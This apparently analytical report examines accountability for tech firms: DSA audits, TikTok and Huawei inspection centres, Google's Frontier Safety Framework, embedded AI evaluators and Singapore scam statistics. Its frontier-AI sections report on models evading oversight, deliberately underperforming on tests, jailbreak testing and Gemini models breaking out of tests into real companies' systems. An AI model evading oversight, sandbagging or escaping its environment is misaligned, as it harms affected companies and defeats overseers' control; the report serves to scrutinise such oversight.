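The audits are weaker evidence about how safe the services are. If EY picked its ten YouTube notices at random from a much larger number, the true share of late responses could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. EY also asked Google to record enough information for an auditor to reproduce the scores in Google's risk assessments, which suggests that EY could not fully do so. Companies also write many of the benchmarks that auditors judge them against. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), from a research project at the University of Amsterdam, counted the disclosure of these benchmarks among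 the useful parts of the first round of audits.

Google's audit results look typical for the industry. About 6% of the audit opinions were negative, and KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) found the same share across all platforms that year, down from 11% the year before.

A company also chooses and pays its own auditor. Google used EY in both years. X, formerly Twitter, received relatively critical opinions from FTI Consulting and then hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) presented the switch as a substitute for carrying out FTI's recommendations. X may have had other reasons, but the switch still gives auditors a reason to avoid criticising clients they want to keep.

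Companies also dispute how far their legal duties reach. In June 2026, MLex's *Google says Shopping unit shouldn't be labelled very large online platform* (2026) reported that Google was challenging the EU's refusal to recategorise Shopping. If Google wins, Shopping should no longer need a yearly audit. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears users' complaints under the Act, has called YouTube the worst platform at cooperating with it, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube disputes this. The body needs a copy of the deleted post to judge a case, so a slow company can delay its work.

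### TikTok's visitor centres

TikTok has the most elaborate programme of invited visits. In March 2020, it announced its first Transparency Center, promising to show visitors how moderators apply its rules and later to give them "insight into our source code" (TikTok, 2020). The pandemic delayed the opening. The Los Angeles centre received its first group of journalists in early 2023, and TikTok now has others in Washington, Singapore and Dublin.

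Visitors hear from executives and work through interactive displays, which Deeplocal, the agency that designed them, describes in *TikTok Transparency and Accountability Center*. Visitors can practise moderating content, look at source code and see a gallery about TikTok's creators. Anchorage Daily News reported in *TikTok launches charm offensive amid calls to ban the app* (2023) that people could visit only by appointment, arranged through TikTok. TikTok (2024) reported that the head of its Irish business called the Dublin site a "showcase" of its teams' work at the opening.

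Tubefilter (2023) pointed out that the first tours came weeks before TikTok's chief executive was due to appear before Congress, and argued that the company wanted to put a positive spin on its operations. In *Is transparency trending on TikTok?*, the Mozilla Foundation asked how TikTok would decide which researchers to admit, what conditions it would attach to their findings, and whether it would commit to independent audits.

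Visitors who are shown source code on a screen also can't tell whether it is the code that runs on people's phones. Even if it is, much of what a recommendation system does depends on the data it has learned from, which isn't in the source code.

TikTok had a separate plan to reassure the American government by having the software company Oracle oversee its algorithm and moderation. Congress was not persuaded, and in 2024 it passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or face a shutdown. According to Lawfare, a key question in the resulting court case was whether anyone could audit the code for signs of manipulation. Visitors could not have determined this by touring the centre.

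### Huawei's evaluation centre

The Chinese telecoms company Huawei owned and paid for a centre in Britain that produced some findings that were very critical of the company. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement with the British government, which was worried about Huawei equipment in the country's phone networks. In 2014 the government added an oversight board, which published a report every year. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government, phone companies and Huawei.

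The harshest assessment was the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019). The board described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering and could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks. In 2018 the centre's staff of about 38 evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies.

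It published enough detail for other engineers to see why. The software for one 4G base station contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six full copies but still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. In places, programmers had given an unsafe function the name of a safe one, so anyone checking the code would probably have missed the problem. The NCSC attributed all this to poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state was responsible.

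Huawei responded to the concerns by promising to spend $2 billion over five years on better software engineering. The NCSC replied that this was only a budget for unspecified activities. The next year's findings included a vulnerability "of national significance", according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*, although Huawei had fixed it before anyone could exploit it.

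The HCSEC Oversight Board's last published report appears to be *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). During 2020, Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported and made good progress, with the phone companies, on replacing an outdated operating system. But the board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software engineering and security.

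By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by 2027, after American sanctions made its future products harder to check. The reports then stopped. Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, chose not to publish the next one, according to a Telegraph story cited in City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. The government has since replaced the oversight committee with "stronger departmental governance arrangements", TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reported. CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, a copy of company register data, listed the company that runs the centre as active in 2026, so the centre may still be testing equipment, but its findings are no longer public.

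### What makes an inspection informative

| Arrangement | Who picks the questions | Who controls access | Who may publish | Must the company fix faults? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Dublin centre | Google, unless an official inquiry takes place | Google | No public rule | No |
| TikTok's centres | TikTok | TikTok | Journalists can report on their visits; the rules for researchers are unclear | No |
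| DSA audits | The law sets the duties, and the company sets many benchmarks | The company must cooperate with the auditor it hires | The company must publish, with redactions | It must fix them or explain why not |
| DSA researcher access | Researchers, with a regulator's approval | A national regulator | The researchers | Not directly |
| Huawei's centre until 2021 | The NCSC, with phone companies and the centre | Huawei, within agreed deadlines | The government | Not by law, but phone companies could buy elsewhere |

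Who pays seems to matter less than one might expect, since Huawei paid for the most damaging findings. EY has worked under both the British system and the DSA. In Britain, it audited the centre's independence from Huawei's head office. Under the terms of reference, the oversight board commissioned that audit, the board's chair and its Huawei deputy chair had to agree on the auditor, and the government paid. Under the DSA, EY works for the company it audits.

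Inspections can reveal much more when the inspectors choose what to examine. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei presented its process for managing software components and some evidence that its engineers followed it. The NCSC's experts then chose a component themselves, OpenSSL, and had searches run on Huawei's live development database. They found an unmanageable number of versions in use, including unsupported ones with known vulnerabilities. The presentation alone would have left them fairly reassured. The HCSEC Oversight Board later called it "vital" that the NCSC alone decide which products to examine, after a contract problem had limited the NCSC's choice in practice.

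Inspectors also need to know that the system they inspect is the one in use. The centre tried to rebuild Huawei's binaries, the files that run on its equipment, from the source code and check that they matched the ones in British networks. In 2018 this was impractical on any useful scale because Huawei's build process was so disorderly. By the end of 2020 the centre had done this for eight product builds. It took years for a team with full access to the code, so a visitor could not do the same in an afternoon.

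Publication lets other people act on what inspectors find. The Huawei reports came out only because the UK government chose to release them, and when it stopped, outsiders could do little about it. A legal duty to publish, like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, is more reliable. Outside evaluators placed inside AI laboratories also face the problem of who has the final say over their reports.

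A company that must fix faults, or at least respond to them publicly, cannot quietly dismiss findings it disagrees with. In 2016 the centre reported many of the problems in Huawei's build process, and Huawei rejected the findings. Three years later, the board wrote that the same problems remained across Huawei's product lines. Google, by contrast, had to answer each of EY's recommendations in public.

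### The danger of letting people in

Companies argue that open access would endanger users and help the people who abuse their services. Both risks are real. Moderation files contain private information about people who never agreed to take part in research. If spammers learned that a filter reacts to the fifth identical comment, they could avoid it by posting only four. Each additional person with access also makes a leak more likely.

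This problem was harder for the Huawei centre, because its staff handled flaws that a hostile state could use against a national phone network. They all needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months, and one who failed to get clearance had to leave in 2018. The government and Huawei both approved the building, and Huawei judged it fit to hold all of the company's source code. The HCSEC Oversight Board still published the number of products tested, the kinds of faults found and a judgement of how serious they were, without a confidential annex.

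Few people have both the skills and the clearance that this level of security requires, and the centre needed about 40 of them to examine one company's products in one country. No regulator could vet hundreds of university researchers that way.

Many useful questions about content moderation can be answered without making the raw files public. A small cleared team could examine a random sample of Google's decisions in Dublin and publish the share that were wrong, without revealing users' names or helping spammers understand the filter. The team could withhold details that would help an attacker until Google has fixed the fault. The privacy and security risks justify limiting who sees the raw files, but they don't justify letting Google choose the sample or withhold the error rate.

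## Promises about frontier models: who carries them out and whether they are kept

On the risk that a company's newest AI model could help somebody make a biological weapon, outsiders have relied largely on promises that AI developers made to governments from 2023 onwards, and on the documents the developers wrote to carry out those promises. Auditors under the Digital Services Act don't test for this risk.

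### What the companies promised governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models before release with help from outsiders, to guard the weights of unreleased models, and to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards.) Few of the commitments had deadlines. Nine more companies joined later.

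Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating when a model's risks would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that point. Anyone could check in February 2025 whether a company had published a framework, but it is much harder to check whether the company would abandon a model, partly because each company decides for itself what is intolerable.

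METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy. Google DeepMind published its first on 17 May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit.

### How Google DeepMind's framework works

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April 2026, was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. The framework starts by setting five "critical capability levels" for the capabilities Google is worried about, each with a recommended level of security for the model's weights.

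| Danger | The model reaches the critical level when it… | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | gives enough help with high-impact attacks to do the same | 2+ |
| Manipulation (exploratory) | can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe results | 2+ |
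| Faster AI research | has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| Automated AI research | can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels come from a scale by RAND, an American research organisation, and higher levels are meant to stop more capable thieves. Google added "2+", which is RAND's level 2 with extra measures, such as background checks and a 24-hour response team, to protect against dishonest employees and well-funded criminal groups.

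Version 3.1 also introduced two lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers weapons, and the other covers a model that can understand its own situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out it significantly undermining human control. Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it keeps the critical levels for threats that need the strictest governance, and applies some protections before a model reaches them.

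Before a new Gemini model is first released outside Google, testers run what the company calls early warning evaluations to check whether the model has reached the critical level for biological weapons. They might ask it for help with the difficult steps in making a pathogen, and judge how much further a novice would get with it than without generative AI. They also give the model tools and extra computing time, as a determined criminal would, because a weak result from a badly equipped model would be falsely reassuring.

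As a safety margin in its tests, Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level, to catch a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. A model that crosses the alert threshold gets a closer analysis and a response plan.

If the model has reached the critical level, engineers add safeguards. They can train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, close accounts or require users to prove who they are. Testers then try to get past these safeguards. The results go into a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google promises not to release the model externally until "the appropriate governance function" has accepted that argument. Later incidents can reopen the question of whether the risk is acceptable.

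This procedure is much more detailed than anything in the India charter, since it links a danger to a test and the test to a decision. But several of its terms are vague. Google gives no figure for "severe" harm or "acceptable" risk, and acknowledges that its assessments involve subjective analysis. A precise number would be mostly guesswork, though, because nobody has good data on how often chatbots help people build weapons.

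More troublingly, Google can take its competitors into account. If another company already offers an equally capable model with few safeguards, Google may decide that releasing its own adds little risk, and it can relax its security for the same reason. This reasoning is sound for a single release, because hiding information that is freely available elsewhere protects nobody. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Google partly concedes this when it writes that its recommendations will work only if the whole field applies them.

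Google's commitments also have exceptions. Google requires the safeguards against misuse only for external releases, though it still secures the weights of models it uses internally. It can skip the full assessment when it gives a model to a small number of trusted testers, provided the governance function accepts the risk. A new version of a released model needs another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google thinks the improvement could undermine its earlier reasoning.

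The level for faster AI research describes what people have already done with a model, while most of the other levels describe what a model can do. Google would reach it only after AI progress had sped up, which is late for a warning. The alert threshold should help, although Google has to judge from its own research records when it is getting close to the level.

### Who can stop a release

Google does not identify the "appropriate governance function" in the framework. The three-sentence governance section describes responsibilities as "clearly defined". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique in the Frontier Risk newsletter, welcomed the tracked levels and stronger security but called the governance section thin and noted the limited accountability to outsiders.

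According to Google's 2026 progress report on responsible AI, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, so it is presumably the body that the framework leaves unnamed. Launches also go to the Futures Council, which advises on long-term risks and consists of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google DeepMind (2025) described a third body, the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews ethics and safety assessments. Google does not appear to have published who sits on the Launch Review forum or how often it has refused a release.

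OpenAI has been clearer about who decides. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, staff test the models and an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. A safety and security committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process and can delay a release. At Anthropic, the 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", who had to inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both companies often revise these documents.

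In each case, the people who approve a release work for the company that wants to sell the model. OpenAI's board committee is formally the most independent of these bodies, but it can act only on what staff tell it, and a long delay could cost the company a lot of money.

Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. Two weeks later, Dragan and Popa (2026) set out Google's approach to the model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The decision is good evidence that Google will accept some commercial cost for safety, but it isn't evidence that the safety reviewers overruled anyone, because Google's executives may also have wanted to withhold the model.

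### No documented link to the centres

No safety engineering centre appears to be responsible for any of this work. Google's pages for Munich, Dublin and Hyderabad don't mention the Frontier Safety Framework, and the framework doesn't mention any centre. Google does not appear to have documented a link for Málaga either, although Málaga is a cybersecurity site and would be a sensible place to test whether a model can break into networks.

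The closest connection is SAIF, the security framework that Google lists on its Hyderabad page and uses to protect the weights of its frontier models. SAIF is therefore relevant to both sets of promises, but that doesn't show that anyone in Hyderabad protects the weights. Google's public policy pages also separate the two sets. The security policy page covers SAIF, scams and secure software but doesn't mention the frontier framework.

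### The responsibility team's move to global affairs

Some of the people who do test Gemini for these dangers changed departments in 2026. In late August, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported on an internal email announcing that Google DeepMind's responsibility team of about 90 people would move to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (2026) summarised the story. The team tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically.

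Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. DIGITIMES reported a related concern that the team would become worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, from the whistleblower support group Blueprint for Free Speech, listed access, independence and threat detection as the things at stake.

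Google answered that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products. This is plausible because Gemini now runs inside Search, Android and many other products, and a team inside the laboratory might see little of what happens to a model after it leaves.

But Google made nearly the opposite argument in April 2024. *Building for our AI future* announced that responsible AI teams were moving from Google's research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". By that reasoning, staff could reasonably worry about moving away from the models. Google was also moving other responsibility teams into its central trust and safety department at the time, so it has never kept all this work in one place.

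Google's Responsible Innovation team, which checked products against the company's AI principles, had previously worked in a compliance office within global affairs. In early 2024 the team lost its leader and Google restructured it, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. This history doesn't prove that the same will happen to the larger team, but it makes the phrase "closer together" less reassuring.

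The worry about independence is more complicated than the worry about access, because the team wasn't independent inside DeepMind either. There it reported to a laboratory that wanted to release its models quickly. Global affairs has a different conflict of interest. Its staff have to persuade governments that Google's models are safe, and it would be awkward if colleagues found otherwise. Kent Walker was speaking as head of this department when he used the Málaga centre in 2022 to argue against restrictions on Google's European business.

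The move was also part of a bigger change. In August 2026, three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously, told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in California. Demis Hassabis was leaving as chief executive, and Google did not plan to replace him. One engineer called this a "small step" in a trend already under way. Three engineers can't represent the whole laboratory, but their account is consistent with what the responsibility staff feared.

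Outsiders could eventually check whether the team still has early access to models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers threat modelling, assessments against both the critical and tracked levels, outside testing for weapons risks, and whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them. The weapons testing therefore continued after the move, but Google would have planned much of it beforehand. The next model will be a better test of whether the team still gets access early enough to matter.

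### The missing model card

The best-known dispute over whether Google kept a promise about frontier models concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the company made available in late March 2025 without a model card. A model card is a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests.

Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later that this apparently broke several promises. Google had agreed under a G7 code of conduct to report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of its advanced systems. It had made similar promises in Seoul and also agreed there to be open about its risk assessments and their results. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the model had been through "pre-release testing", including internal evaluations.

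The spokesperson's reply that Google had done the tests didn't address the complaint, which was that it hadn't published the results. Google also called the March version "experimental" and said that documentation would follow. It published a short model card in mid-April and a fuller one later that month, but many critics were still unhappy. In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google denied this.

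Google probably kept the literal terms of most of its promises but did not fulfil their purpose. It has a technical defence, since the Seoul text did not say how many days after a release a company must publish. But the label "experimental" makes little difference to the risk if large numbers of people can already use the model. Publishing a safety assessment is meant to let others find mistakes while there is still time to correct them, and a model card that arrives weeks late can't fully do that.

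The Argon report is a great improvement. Its section on weapons risks alone takes up about ten pages. Google still sets the threshold for publishing such a report and chooses the publication date.

### What the scorecards measure

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023. They gave points for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

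The companies did worst on protecting unreleased model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no qualifying public evidence that the company had kept this promise, so a company with excellent security would score zero if it told nobody about it. A company could also score quite well with mediocre security by describing it at length.

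Companies have a legitimate reason to withhold security details, as the Huawei centre's staff did with unfixed flaws. They could still publish which RAND level they meet, or let an auditor confirm it, without making theft easier. The low scores are fair criticism of the promise as a public commitment, even if they are weak evidence of how good the companies' security is.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies. A panel of outside experts reads public documents and companies' answers to a survey, then assigns letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, ahead of the other five companies. The grades cover much more than the White House promises, including how companies plan to control far more capable systems. They also depend more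 on the judgement of the panel, which the institute chose.

The two scorecards' results can't be compared directly, so they don't show that OpenAI's safety got worse between them. Neither measures how much harm a company's models cause, and a company could raise its marks in either by publishing more. OpenAI has published more through a public hub, described in Digital Watch's *OpenAI launches AI safety hub*, which gives its test results on harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and false statements. The hub helps people compare successive models, but OpenAI chooses which tests appear there.

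Anthropic has published a goal that is closer to a testable commitment. In February 2026 it set out to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would at least match all the participants combined in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find flaws. The goal applied only to the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed it on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

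That goal specified an action, a date and a measure, and Anthropic had stated how confident it was of success. Anthropic also wrote the comparison in which it concluded that it had succeeded, so the assessment was not independent.

Google probably has better evidence about its own compliance than anyone compiling a scorecard could gather. It assesses at least once a year whether it has followed the Frontier Safety Framework. It sends the result to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" but does not promise to publish it. Google says only that it would "aim to" inform the authorities if a model posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety.

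### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In late 2026, two of Google's competitors began letting outsiders see more than a finished report. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners who work full-time inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

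In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Evaluators in this position might learn things that scorecards and model cards would not show, such as whether testers had enough time before a launch or whether a manager softened a worrying result.

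The comparison with bank examiners is a little generous to Anthropic. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers and a bank can't dismiss them, whereas METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have given its evaluators the power to block a release. OpenAI's evaluators work within agreed scopes, which is also a limitation, given how much the British experts learned by choosing for themselves which part of Huawei's code to examine. But both arrangements give evaluators a better right to publish than Huawei's did.

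Google does not appear to have announced anything equivalent. However, in the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI*, the company agreed to give the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, "priority technical access" to its models. The Argon report also has sections on independent outside testing. Both arrangements let outsiders examine a model, but neither seems to let them observe how Google makes its decisions.

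### The Gemini models that entered real companies' systems

*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, published by The Indian Express in September 2026, described cases in which Gemini models got into the systems of real companies, and Google confirmed that this had happened during tests. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar safety failures with their own models that summer.

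Google's framework only partly covers this kind of event. Its critical level for cyberattacks covers a person using a model to attack someone, and no criminal was involved here. The tracked level for stealth fits better because it covers models that might undermine human control. For models that reach that level, Google promises to assess the risk regularly, including the risk from sensitive uses inside the company.

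Google's examples of sensitive internal uses are building security infrastructure and automating AI research, so it is not obvious that a test counts. In the framework, testing is how Google discovers that a model is dangerous, and there is very little about the danger of the test itself. Google mentions isolated environments as a possible way to protect a model's weights from attackers when it processes untrusted material, not as a way to stop a model from getting out, as these models did.

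Google never claimed that the framework covered every accident, so it would be too harsh to say that it failed. Google can also revise its risk assessments under the framework as it learns from incidents. The Argon report's chapter on "AI control" has a part on monitoring and prevention, so the company was at least working on the general problem by October.

A rule for safer tests would not require scientific advances. Testers could keep a model off the internet, or let it reach only the machines it is supposed to attack. CAPSEM already does something similar for coding agents. Applying such barriers to every dangerous test is ordinary security engineering, which is much closer to the skills of the staff in Málaga and Hyderabad than the rest of the frontier framework is.

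## Measuring whether a centre reduces harm

Nobody can count the biological attacks that a frontier safety framework has prevented. Scams are easier to study because they happen every day and many victims report them to the police or a bank. If Google's centres reduce harm, outsiders probably have the best chance of seeing it in fraud.

People often confuse three questions: whether the protection worked, meaning that people who had it lost less than they would have without it; whether harm fell overall; and whether the centre caused the fall. The answers can differ. A scam filter may stop thousands of frauds in a year while total losses still rise because criminals try much harder. Losses may fall because the police arrested a gang, even if the filter did nothing. If losses fall because of a filter that another office built, the centre deserves no credit.

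An activity measure, such as the number of installations blocked, counts what a safety system did, so it can't be used to answer any of these questions. The second question can be answered with an outcome measure, which counts the harm itself, such as the amount of money stolen. Answering the first requires both an outcome measure and a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the protection. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it from unprotected people or places.

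Measuring the centre's effect requires a different counterfactual, in which the centre doesn't exist but the protection might. The centre's additionality is the part of the result that would not have happened without it, which can be much smaller than the full result. Suppose the centre's filter prevents 1,200 frauds a year, and engineers in another city would have launched the same filter three months later. The centre's contribution is then three months of protection, or about 300 frauds prevented.

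### What a blocked installation means

Google reported early on that its fraud block in Singapore had stopped about 900,000 attempts on 200,000 devices. For India, it reported nearly 60 million blocked attempts on 13 million devices by the time of the charter. Both work out at about 4.5 attempts per device. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024* reports that the Singapore total had risen to 1.6 million attempts on 370,000 devices by December 2024, or 4.3 per device.

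The number of devices is therefore less than a quarter of Google's headline total. People whose installation fails often try again, and a scammer chatting with them will tell them to. If a victim's installation fails four times and then succeeds after they turn Play Protect off, Google's total rises by four even though the victim still loses the money.

Even the number of devices is far too high to be a count of victims saved. Singapore had about 1,900 malware-enabled scam cases in 2023, the year before the block. If the owner of each of the 370,000 devices would have lost money without the block, Singapore would have had nearly 200 times as many victims in 2024. Most of these people were presumably installing something harmless, or something harmful that would never have led to a theft. Unreported cases could explain only a small part of the difference.

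### Singapore before and after the block

Singapore is the best place to look for an effect on victims because Google introduced the block there first, in February 2024, and the police publish unusually detailed statistics. No safety engineering centre appears to have been involved, so the Singapore figures can help answer only the first two questions.

The police do not appear to have published a complete series for malware-enabled scams. There seems to be no separate count for 2022, and in 2025 and 2026 these scams were too rare to appear in the tables of the ten most common types, so the tenth entry in each table is an upper limit on their number. The figures for the first half of 2025 come from *insurance service scam singapore* (askpakdeh, 2025), a blog post that seems to reproduce a news report, and are consistent with the police tables.

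| Period | Malware-enabled scam cases | Amount lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No separate count found | No separate count found |
| 2023 | About 1,900 | S$34.1 million |
| 2024 | 289 | S$129.1 million |
| January to June 2025 | 363 | S$5.5 million |
| All of 2025 | No more than 917 | No separate count found |
| January to June 2026 | No more than 353 | No separate count found |

Cases fell by 84.8% in 2024, but losses nearly quadrupled because of a single theft of about S$125 million in cryptocurrency. An Android protection could not have stopped that theft, because the victim ran a malicious script on a laptop after clicking on links to a fake job interview. Excluding that theft, losses fell by 88%, to about S$4.1 million. The same year's figures could therefore be used to praise or attack the block, depending on whether someone quoted cases or total losses.

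The total number of scam cases doesn't show whether the block reduced harm. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, the total rose by 10.6% in 2024, the year the block arrived, and fell by 27.6%, or 14,193 cases, in 2025. Malware accounted for only 289 cases in 2024, so even if it had disappeared, that would explain about 2% of the fall.

### A difference-in-differences estimate

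A before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing else changed. A difference-in-differences estimate relaxes this assumption by using a second group that the protection could not have affected. If scams of every kind were rising, malware scams would probably have risen too, and the second group shows roughly how much.

The comparison group here should be scams in which the victim installs nothing. Eight of the ten types in the police table for 2024 fit reasonably well: e-commerce, phishing, fake friend calls, impersonation of officials, sexual services, loans, internet love and social media impersonation. Job and investment scams don't fit, because some use fake apps.

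| | 2023 | 2024 | 2024 ÷ 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware-enabled scams | 1,900 | 289 | 0.152 |
| Eight types that need no installed app | 28,011 | 29,796 | 1.064 |

The usual formula subtracts one group's change from the other's. These groups are of such different sizes that it makes more sense to compare ratios, which is the same as subtracting the changes in their logarithms:

> Effect = (malware 2024 ÷ malware 2023) ÷ (comparison 2024 ÷ comparison 2023) − 1
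>
> = 0.152 ÷ 1.064 − 1 = −0.86

If malware scams had grown at the same rate as other scams, Singapore would have had about 2,021 of them in 2024. It had 289, about 1,730 (86%) fewer. Even if the block prevented all of those 1,730 cases, Google would have blocked more than 900 installations for each one.

The block almost certainly didn't cause all of the improvement. The method works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the block. The usual check is whether they moved in parallel before it, but nobody can do that here because there is no figure for 2022.

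There is also good reason to doubt that Google's block caused the decline in malware scams, which were new in 2023 and might have declined anyway. New scams can rise and collapse quickly for reasons unrelated to a phone's malware scanner. Criminals in Singapore began posing as insurance staff in 2025, and the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025) recorded 791 cases by June. The total for the year was 1,003, so only about 212 came in the second half, a fall of 73%. Google's block can't have had much to do with that fall, because most of the victims transferred the money themselves.

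Banks had also begun blocking the same fraud before Google did. OCBC (2023) launched an anti-malware feature on 5 August 2023, six months before Google's pilot, and reported a month later that no customer with the updated app had lost money to a malware scam. That is the bank's own count over a short period, and people who update their apps promptly may be more careful anyway. Other major banks introduced similar features. In The Star's *13% of phishing scams analysed likely to be AI-generated* (2024), David Koh, the head of Singapore's cybersecurity agency, suggested that such measures might explain why total scam losses fell in 2023. In 2024 the banks also phased out texted one-time passwords for logins by customers with a digital token in their banking app, which made the codes that the malware was stealing less useful.

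In February 2024, the month of Google's launch, new offences also took effect for people who lend their bank accounts to scammers, and the government began to apply an act that lets it order online services to remove criminal content. These laws matter less for the estimate than the banks' measures do, because they apply to scams in general and so should have reduced scams in both groups, with the effects largely cancelling out. The banks' anti-malware features affected only the malware group, so the estimate can't separate their effect from that of Google's block.

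The estimated effect also depends on the comparison group. It shrinks from 86% to 67% if the group includes only social media impersonation, which fell by more than half, and grows to 91% if it includes only investment scams, which rose by 69%. Fake friend calls fell by 39%, which the police attributed to the break-up of three gangs in Malaysia, so a separate intervention affected that category.

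The later figures most weaken the case for crediting the block. Malware cases rose from 99 in the first half of 2024 to 190 in the second half and 363 in the first half of 2025, and the block was in place for nearly all of that time. Over the same year, the total for seven comparison types in the police's half-yearly table fell by about a quarter, so malware scams became almost five times as common relative to those types. Criminals may have found a way around the block, for example by coaching victims to turn Play Protect off. The 363 cases were still well below the 2023 average of 950 per half-year, and the number does not seem to have risen further by 2026.

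The police attributed the 2024 fall to several measures by the government and by partners "like the banks and telcos", which seems about right. The block probably helped, since it stops the kind of app these scams rely on, but the public figures are too crude to show how much.

Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, went further in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Effectiveness of Scam Prevention Measures and Whether Further Measures Will Be Taken* (2025), telling parliament that cases and losses "would be much higher" without the country's many measures. This claim about what would have happened without the measures may well be true, but the falling totals are not enough to prove it.

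### Whether the scammers moved elsewhere

A protection that stops one kind of fraud can leave the public no better off if criminals switch to another kind, an effect called displacement.

Impersonation of officials is an obvious candidate. A caller claims to be from a bank, passes the victim to a supposed police officer, and persuades them to move their savings to a "safe" account. The victim doesn't need to install an app. These cases rose by 68% in 2024 and by 123.6% in 2025, to 3,363.

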